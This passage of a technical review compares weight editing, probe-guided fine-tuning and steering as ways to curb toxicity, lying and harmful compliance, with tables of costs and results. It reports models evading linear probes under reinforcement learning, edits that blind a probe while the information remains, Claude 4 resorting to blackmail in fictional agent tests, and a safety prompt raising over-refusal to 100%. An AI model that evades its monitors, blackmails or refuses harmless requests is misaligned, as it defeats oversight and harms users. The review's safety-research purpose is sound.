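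The restricted version preserved general ability reasonably well. MMLU scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B stayed within 1.5 points of the originals. The largest drop was 8.5 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, after Llama was edited to suppress sexual content.

### Weight directions as a warning sign

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Fierro and Roger tried to detect this from the weights alone. They computed the cosine similarity between the weight change $\tau$ from a fine-tune and an "evil" weight direction, $\cos(\tau,w_{\text{evil}})$. With a few exceptions, the similarity distinguished fine-tunes on data that causes emergent misalignment from control fine-tunes.

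This check is appealing because nobody has to find a question on which the model misbehaves. But it gives only one number of uncertain reliability, and Fierro and Roger doubt that the number is precise enough to act on. They also expect the check to miss misalignment that comes from a model's reasoning at run time rather than from a persona that training encouraged.

Some plausible weight directions do not work. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared the weight changes from three completed misaligning fine-tunes with the direction in which a misalignment score rises fastest at the original weights. The cosine similarities were only about 0.003, lower than for a first training step on harmless chat.

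Activations may be better than weight changes for detecting dangerous fine-tuning, at least for anyone who can calibrate a monitor. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that tracks how far hidden states drift along seven trait directions, including honesty and power-seeking. On fine-tuning datasets it had not seen, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. A monitor that used only the overall size of the LoRA weight change missed half the dangerous checkpoints.

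The comparison isn't evidence against Fierro and Roger's check, because Nghiem and colleagues didn't test the direction of the weight change. Their monitor also needs earlier fine-tuning runs in which the misbehaviour has been measured. It usually raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the danger threshold, so it is mainly useful for deciding when to run more demanding tests.

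Fierro and Roger are cautious about the whole method. Their tasks were simple, they studied one form of weight addition, and their main comparison used one kind of activation steering. They measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. They also warn that a direction built from behaviour people can recognise may leave subtler misalignment in place.

### Training against a probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe to train the model instead of editing its weights with a formula. They had Gemma 3 1B, a model without safety training, reply to toxic online comments. They trained each probe on 500 replies, which a separate toxicity classifier had labelled. The probe's input was the hidden state at layer 20, averaged over the tokens of the reply.

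In the DPO version, the model writes five replies to each of 10,000 comments. For each comment, the reply with the lowest probe score becomes the preferred one and the reply with the highest becomes the rejected one. The model is then trained on these pairs with standard DPO, using LoRA. The probe only chooses the pairs, so gradients never pass through it.

The supervised version adds the probe's output to the loss. For a probe with weights $v$ and constant $b$, reading the hidden state $h$,

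$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\,P,\qquad P=\sigma(v\cdot h+b),\qquad \frac{\partial(\lambda P)}{\partial h}=\lambda\,P(1-P)\,v ,$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Gradient descent therefore pushes the hidden state directly against the probe's direction, and the LoRA weights change to produce that shift. The push is strongest when the probe is undecided. At $P=0.99$, it is 25 times weaker than at $P=0.5$, so the most obviously toxic states get little correction.

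The DPO version was meant to make the model less toxic. The supervised version trained the model on toxic comments, and the penalty was meant to keep the model from becoming more toxic as a result.

The table also gives AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic reply above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Held-out probes were trained before the fine-tuning but not used in it, and retrained probes were fitted to the fine-tuned model.

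| Training | Toxic replies | Wikipedia perplexity | AUC: probes used / held-out / retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by text classifier | 11% | 37.2 | – / 0.866 / 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 37.0 | 0.977 / 0.938 / 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 36.9 | 0.987 / 0.994 / 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 34.2 | 0.974 / 0.957 / 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 33.9 | 0.942 / 0.947 / 0.973 |
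| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 34.0 | 0.958 / 0.943 / 0.957 |

DPO with a probe lowered toxicity from 23% to about 15%, with no sign of damage in perplexity on Wikipedia text. The text classifier did slightly better, as Wehner and Fritz expected, because toxicity is easy to see in the text. They chose toxicity as a test case for behaviours that are harder to see, such as deception.

The penalty in supervised training lowered toxicity by only three points, or three replies on 100 test prompts. That difference could easily be chance, especially since each method ran with only one random seed. The gap between one probe and ten in the DPO runs could easily be chance too.

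Probe scores can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own answers. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports 58% fewer hallucinations when this training was combined with generating 32 candidate answers and keeping the best. A probe for one fault doesn't measure the other qualities of an answer, so the method also uses a language model to judge those.

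### Whether the probe still detects toxicity

A model trained against a toxicity probe could change its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects toxicity, yet still write the same insults. Wehner and Fritz found little sign of this. The probes used for DPO still separated toxic from harmless replies almost perfectly. In the supervised runs, AUC fell slightly for the probes used in training, but retraining a probe recovered the lost AUC.

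They suggest that DPO favours keeping the features that the probe reads, because the model has to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. A simpler explanation may be that the pairs are fixed before training starts, so the model can lower its loss only by changing which replies it tends to write, not by hiding toxic ones from the probe. Neither explanation accounts for the drop in AUC after DPO with the text classifier, though that model's few remaining toxic replies may have been mild and therefore harder to detect.

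Sampling noise is another possibility. If the AUC figures come from the same 100 prompts, the classifier run has only 11 toxic replies, which would give a standard error of about 0.07. Wehner and Fritz also cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which models trained with reinforcement learning did learn to evade linear probes. In that setting, the probe keeps scoring new answers, so evading it can increase the model's reward.

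AUC measures only how well a probe ranks toxic replies above harmless ones. Suppose a probe gives toxic replies scores of 3 and 4, gives harmless ones −1 and 0, and flags anything above a cut-off of 1. If training lowers every score by 4, AUC is still 1, but the probe no longer flags anything. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened and recommend resetting the cut-off.

Ordinary fine-tuning that doesn't target a probe seems to be less of a problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that harmfulness probes from four base models transfer to later versions of those models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, an honesty direction from Llama 3.3 70B still worked after training on risky financial advice had made the model misaligned. Steering along it raised honesty from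 46.2% to as much as 79.4%.

Whether a probe still works after further training also depends on the position it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that, after further training, authorship probes from base models still worked at the positions of the text itself but transferred only partly to the position where the model forms its answer. Many refusal directions come from this answer position, so they may need checking after any substantial training.

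### The same doubt about closed-form edits

A closed-form edit doesn't search for ways to lower a probe's score, so it can't train the model to evade the probe. But it can still make the score meaningless. If an editor projects the probe's direction out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, the probe gives every text the same score, however abusive the text is, so the score shows only that the editor applied the formula correctly.

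Projecting out a probe's direction may leave the information in the hidden state. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a hidden state stores the same fact twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first entry. Projecting out that entry leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe can no longer detect $y$, but a new probe can recover it from the second entry, and so can the model.

Jiang tested this on small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one probe direction from the hidden states, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Removing directions repeatedly until no linear probe beat chance had a much larger effect, reducing the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by under 3%.

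Toxicity is less clear-cut than bracket counting, but it probably has the same kind of redundancy. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes did the same job, yet their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. When two directions are that similar, projecting out one leaves the other with 97% of its length. This may be one reason removing several toxic directions can work better than removing one.

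The doubt is weaker for model surgery. That edit uses the probe to change when neurons switch on, but not what they output, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the probe's reading will fall. The modest fall that Wang and colleagues measured is therefore some evidence of a real change. A fall in the reading of a probe trained on different comments would be better evidence, because that probe wouldn't have been used to choose the neurons or move their gates.

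Fitting a new probe to the edited model takes little compute, but it only shows whether toxicity is still readable. That could be true even of a model that behaves well, because a model has to represent toxicity to recognise an insult and answer it politely. Wehner and Fritz likewise can't tell whether their DPO models have stopped producing toxic thoughts or only toxic replies. The new probe also needs fresh labels. A text classifier can supply them for toxicity, but that makes the probe less necessary. Reliable labels are much harder to get for deception, where a probe would be most useful.

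## What the edits cost, compared with fine-tuning

Editing weights with a formula avoids a long training run, but someone still has to label texts, search for settings and test the edited model. The table compares the main methods. Each row gives results for one model, except the row on rescaling, which gives averages over five models. The tests differ between rows, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared.

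| Method and model | Source of the direction or contrast | Weights changed | Data | Gradients through the model | Main effect | Measured loss | Fine-tuning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe subtraction, GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity probe | None (acts on hidden states) | 561,808 labelled comments | No | Toxicity 0.453 → 0.245 | Perplexity +1.9 | DPO |
| Model surgery, Llama 2 7B | Toxicity probe | 1%, in gate rows | Labelled comments | No | Toxic continuations 51.4% → 5.2% | Average ability −1.0 | LoRA, DPO |
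| ProFS, Mistral 7B | Paired texts | MLP output matrices in upper layers | 500 pairs | No | Toxicity 42.5% → 30.4% | Average ability −1.0 | DPO |
| GLOSS, Qwen3 8B | Paired texts, pooled over layers | MLP output matrices in most layers | Pairs and a word list | No | Toxicity 0.452 → 0.253 | Perplexity +0.8 | DPO |
| ROSI, Yi 6B | Harmful and harmless requests | Every output matrix | 50 pairs | No | Harmful requests refused 81.3% → 99.5% | MMLU changed by at most 0.6 | None |
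| *Steer2Edit*, Llama 2 7B Chat | Refusals and helpful answers | Mostly a few attention heads | The model's own responses | No | Jailbreaks refused 49.9% → 88.2% | Average ability −7.5 | Full fine-tuning, LoRA |
| Rescaling on instruction, average of five models | Orders to lie and to be truthful | Up to 4% of each matrix | 25 questions | No | Honest replies 63.0% → 84.9% | MMLU −3.4 | None |
| Contrastive weight steering (restricted), Gemma 3 4B | Two opposite fine-tunes | Under 5% | Harmful prompts, each answered both ways | Yes | Harmful crime requests refused 34.8% → 90.8% | MMLU within 1.5 | Refusal-only training |
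| DPO on probe-ranked replies, Gemma 3 1B | Toxicity probe | LoRA matrices | 500 labelled replies, 10,000 comments | Yes | Toxic replies 23% → 14% | None in perplexity | DPO with a text classifier |

Many of the fine-tuning baselines had a handicap, such as mislabelled comments, few preference pairs or training examples that contained only refusals.

### Where the time goes

Few papers report how much time or memory their methods need. Si and colleagues list a measurement of either for only eight of the 27 papers in their survey, and ProFS, the only weight edit they cover, is not among the eight. They also left weight editing out of their own tests because they saw it as mainly a filter for toxic text and were interested in safety more broadly. Their measurements still help estimate the time and memory that the alternatives need.

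Computing the edit is usually the quickest step. In model surgery, training the probe takes nearly all of the reported half hour. The reduction in memory is less impressive, at 22%. Wang and colleagues measured 29.6 GB for their edit and 38.1 GB for the fine-tuning baselines. The 29.6 GB is more than twice the size of Llama 2 7B's weights at two bytes each, so they probably stored the weights at four bytes each. They also report identical times and memory for LoRA, DPO and the task vector, which suggests that they used one measurement for all three.

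An editing method that needs little data can still depend on extensive labelling done for an earlier dataset. ProFS needs only 500 pairs, but Lee and colleagues had generated the toxic half of them with a probe trained on half a million labelled comments. Anyone applying ProFS to a behaviour without a ready-made dataset would have to write or generate the pairs first.

The search for settings is the cost that published times most often omit. A rough formula for the total is

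$$C = C_{\text{data}}+C_{\text{direction}}+n\,(c_{\text{edit}}+c_{\text{test}}),$$

where $n$ is the number of settings tried. A paper can truthfully report that its edit takes two minutes, which is $c_{\text{edit}}$ for a single setting, while $n\,c_{\text{test}}$ comes to hours, as it does for the edit against lying. Wang and colleagues list an edit strength of 1.08 for toxicity and 1 for their other tasks, without the time it took to find these values.

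*Steer2Edit* reports that its search finishes "within minutes per model", which is hard to reconcile with the 250 settings in its two grids for Llama 2 7B. Even a full hour would leave only 14 seconds per setting, and in Si and colleagues' measurements the same model took 8.6 seconds to write one answer to an open-ended question. Discarding broken settings early and answering many prompts at once would save a lot of time, but the validation set must still have been very small or the hardware very fast.

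A small validation set also exaggerates the success rate of the best-scoring setting. Suppose 30 settings all have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on a separate sample of 100 prompts. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the highest of the 30 will typically be about 10 points too high. Using the same prompts for every setting reduces the exaggeration, but the final test still needs fresh prompts.

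Fine-tuning also needs a search over learning rates, training lengths and data mixtures, and each trial is a new training run. Edits are easier to tune because, once the direction is known, trying another edit strength takes little more work than the test itself. The final evaluation takes the same amount of work for both methods, because a fine-tuned model and an edited one need the same checks.

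### Running the edited model

An edited model performs the same operations as the original, so it takes the same time per token. This is an advantage over methods that intervene during generation, but not over fine-tuning, because LoRA's matrices can be merged into the weights.

The size of the advantage depends on the alternative. Si and colleagues timed Llama 2 7B Chat on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The last column of the table shows their average time per answer divided by the average answer length.

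| Method | Seconds per answer | Tokens per answer | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.62 | 323.5 | 26.6 |
| Steering with a refusal vector | 10.77 | 402.5 | 26.8 |
| Steering with a sycophancy vector | 8.00 | 300.8 | 26.6 |
| Projecting activations for truthfulness | 10.20 | 341.4 | 29.9 |
| Contrastive decoding | 19.31 | 355.6 | 54.3 |

Simple steering takes almost no extra time per token. The refusal vector slowed answers by making them longer, and a weight edit could do the same. Contrastive decoding doubles the time per token because it runs the model twice.

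The better argument for editing weights is practical. *Steer2Edit* points out that fast serving software is built for a fixed sequence of operations, which activation steering interrupts, though it concedes that extra engineering can solve this. But an operator can apply steering to one customer and not another, while edited weights require a separate version of the changed matrices for each policy.

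### What the usual tests miss

A model can still do well on multiple-choice questions after it has stopped writing usable answers. Si and colleagues tested a method that projects activations to reduce bias. In Llama 3.1 70B, it raised the MMLU score from 63.8% to 72.2% but lowered the MT-Bench grade from 8.95 to 1.81 out of 10. In the 8B version, MMLU rose by about one point and MT-Bench fell from 7.50 to 1.01. Small errors can accumulate when a model writes an answer, because it builds on its own output hundreds of times, whereas a multiple-choice question only requires it to rank four options once.

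These are activation methods, but the same tests could miss the same failure in an edited model. One of Si and colleagues' results probably doesn't apply to weight edits, however. Steering Mistral 7B with a sycophancy vector cut its MT-Bench grade from 8.18 to 1.74 but left its MMLU score at exactly 55.6%. The MMLU score was also exactly unchanged in two of the other three models, so the vector, unlike a weight edit, which is always active, may not have been active when the models chose their answers.

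Grades for open-ended answers can miss over-refusal. SAGE, a prompt that tells a model to judge whether a request is safe before answering, raised Mistral's MT-Bench grade to 9.05. But Mistral's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 9% to 100%. Si and colleagues detect refusals by matching phrases, so they may have counted some of the safety judgements that SAGE elicits as refusals. Even so, anyone editing a model needs prompts like XSTest's to check for over-refusal.

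Resistance to one attack is also a poor guide to resistance to another. With SAGE, Mistral resisted 98% of the attacks produced by GCG, which optimises a suffix, but none of those produced by AutoDAN, another automated method. Si and colleagues generated these prompts in advance, so the tests probably understate what an adaptive attacker could do, as do the tests of ROSI, which used fixed jailbreaks.

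The largest gap in the testing is long tasks in which a model uses tools. The edits in the table were tested mostly on single replies, short continuations and exam questions. If an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.5% to 99%, the difference will hardly show on most benchmarks. But over 100 steps, if the model can't recover from a mistake, the success rate falls from 61% to 37%.

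Safety in conversation may not carry over to such tasks either. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail when it acted as an agent in fictional dilemmas. An edit whose direction comes from chat replies could easily have the same limitation.

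### Repeated edits

Edits add up quickly if a model's owner makes one for each new complaint. Most research on repeated edits has studied edits to a model's factual knowledge, and its findings are a good reason for caution.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) made 2,000 factual edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds, using MEMIT, which changes many facts at once by updating MLP output matrices. Language understanding and the success of the edits both held up at first, deteriorated rapidly after the tenth round and then collapsed almost completely. The paper links the collapse to the edits gradually distorting the directions along which each matrix stretches its input most. But the sharpest distortion came only after about round 15, when the model was already failing, so the distortion may be partly a symptom of the collapse.

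*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports a longer test, with 20,877 edits. Models edited with four earlier methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, fell to near-zero scores on language tasks, typically within 4,000 edits. A fifth method, which anchors the size of the updates, avoided collapse through all the edits, although the model's score on one task fell noticeably.

The usual checks on an edit can miss this kind of damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five combinations of model and method. After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.3%) and an aggressive form of LoRA on Mistral (21.3%) all scored near chance on MMLU. Yet all the edits still registered as successful, and neighbouring facts looked unharmed. MEMIT on Qwen kept an MMLU score of 60.5%, so the outcome is hard to predict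 from the method alone. The MEMIT runs used fewer samples than the published method to estimate which existing knowledge to protect, which may have made them more destructive. The LoRA result shows that repeated fine-tuning can also ruin a model.

An edit can also work on the exact prompt it targeted but fail when that prompt is reworded. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that when edits are made one after another, current methods perform worse on reworded prompts than on the edited ones.

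Behaviour edits are fewer than factual edits but generally larger, and they may add up faster. The total size of $n$ updates of size $\varepsilon$ is about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ if they point in unrelated directions and $\varepsilon n$ if they all point the same way. A hundred edits therefore add up to about ten times the size of a single edit in the first case and a hundred times in the second. Edits about different facts are probably closer to the first case, and a series of edits that each strengthen refusal is probably closer to the second.

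There is little direct evidence on behaviour. Stacking two edits on Llama 2 reduced its ability no more than expected from the loss each caused alone, but ten detoxifying edits with DINM damaged several newer models.

Projection can also fail when a second projection partly undoes the first. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from an output of (5, 5) leaves (0, 5). Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from that gives (−2.4, 1.8), which again has a component along the first direction. This happens whenever the two directions are not perpendicular. Removing them as a single subspace avoids the problem.

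It seems safer to recompute all the edits together from the original weights than to edit a model that has already been edited. Work on editing facts supports this. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), a procedure equivalent to making all the edits in one batch preserved language understanding after 10,000 edits and kept the size of the weights fairly stable. Methods that restrain each new edit based on earlier ones slowed the damage, but their performance could still deteriorate after thousands of edits.

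### Whether edits survive later training

Developers often fine-tune models further, for instance to adapt them to a company's documents. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested how fine-tuning on data unrelated to the edited facts affects factual edits, in 254 configurations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of training. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 edits to question-answering facts that were successful before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

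| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Most edits in GPT-J survived fine-tuning, while full fine-tuning erased most of those in Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is more destructive than LoRA on average, but that average combines opposite results from different models. They also found that fine-tuning shifts activations much further than editing does, and in a nearly perpendicular direction, so it seems to overwhelm the edits more than reverse them.

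Freezing the edited layers and training only the others offered, at best, no clear protection for the edits. Cheng and colleagues report that this erased more edits than training every layer, which would be very surprising, but they may have compared two different models. The all-layer success rates they print for Llama 2 in this comparison, 98% after 100 edits and 90.55% after 1,000, match their earlier figures for GPT-2 XL. Their earlier figures for Llama 2 were 66% or lower, about the same as with the edited layers frozen.

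Behaviour edits might last longer than factual ones, since they don't depend on producing one exact word, but these experiments don't test that. The formulas do suggest which edits are easiest to restore. If fine-tuning adds a change $D$ to a projected matrix, then

$$W''=(I-P)W+D,$$

and the matrix can write along the removed directions again only through $PD$. Applying the same projection a second time removes that part and leaves the rest of the training in place. It takes seconds, although the behaviour's direction may have moved during training and need to be measured again. Reapplying an additive edit such as model surgery is riskier, because whatever survived of the first edit would then be counted twice. The simplest solution is to fine-tune first and edit last, the order for which SPECTRA was designed.

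Reversing the same edits can weaken safeguards. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that editing could push AI agents towards harmful as well as ethical behaviour.

### How well alignment training generalises

Fine-tuning is the natural baseline for judging these edits, but its results depend heavily on the training data. Kutasov and colleagues used tests that tempt a model to do something unethical, such as blackmail or sabotaging research, in pursuit of a goal. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to the tests, in which the model behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

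Misbehaviour fell much further, to about 3%, when the training examples for the same kind of scenario included the model's ethical reasoning as well as the right action. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%. But training this close to the test generalised poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

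Another dataset consisted of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of it matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also generalised better, with stronger results on a broader audit. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

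These results change how fine-tuning compares with model surgery. Training a model with seven billion weights on three million tokens takes about $6\times(7\times10^9)\times(3\times10^6)$, or $1.3\times10^{17}$, operations. A graphics card doing $10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in about 20 minutes, less than the half hour reported for model surgery. Training still needs more memory than surgery, and a smaller model might not learn as much from the same data. But with a good dataset, training can be short, and most of the effort goes into writing the examples.

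Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19% by training on texts about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on documents describing different principles. The results of a fine-tuning baseline therefore depend on the model's earlier training as well as the new dataset.

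Weight edits may be just as prone to fixing only what the test measures. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested their honesty edit on held-out items, but these contained the same kind of lie as the items used to choose its settings, and the edit had no effect on lies the model told without being instructed to. An audit like Kutasov and colleagues', with situations unlike those used to build the edit, would better test whether the behaviour has changed more broadly.
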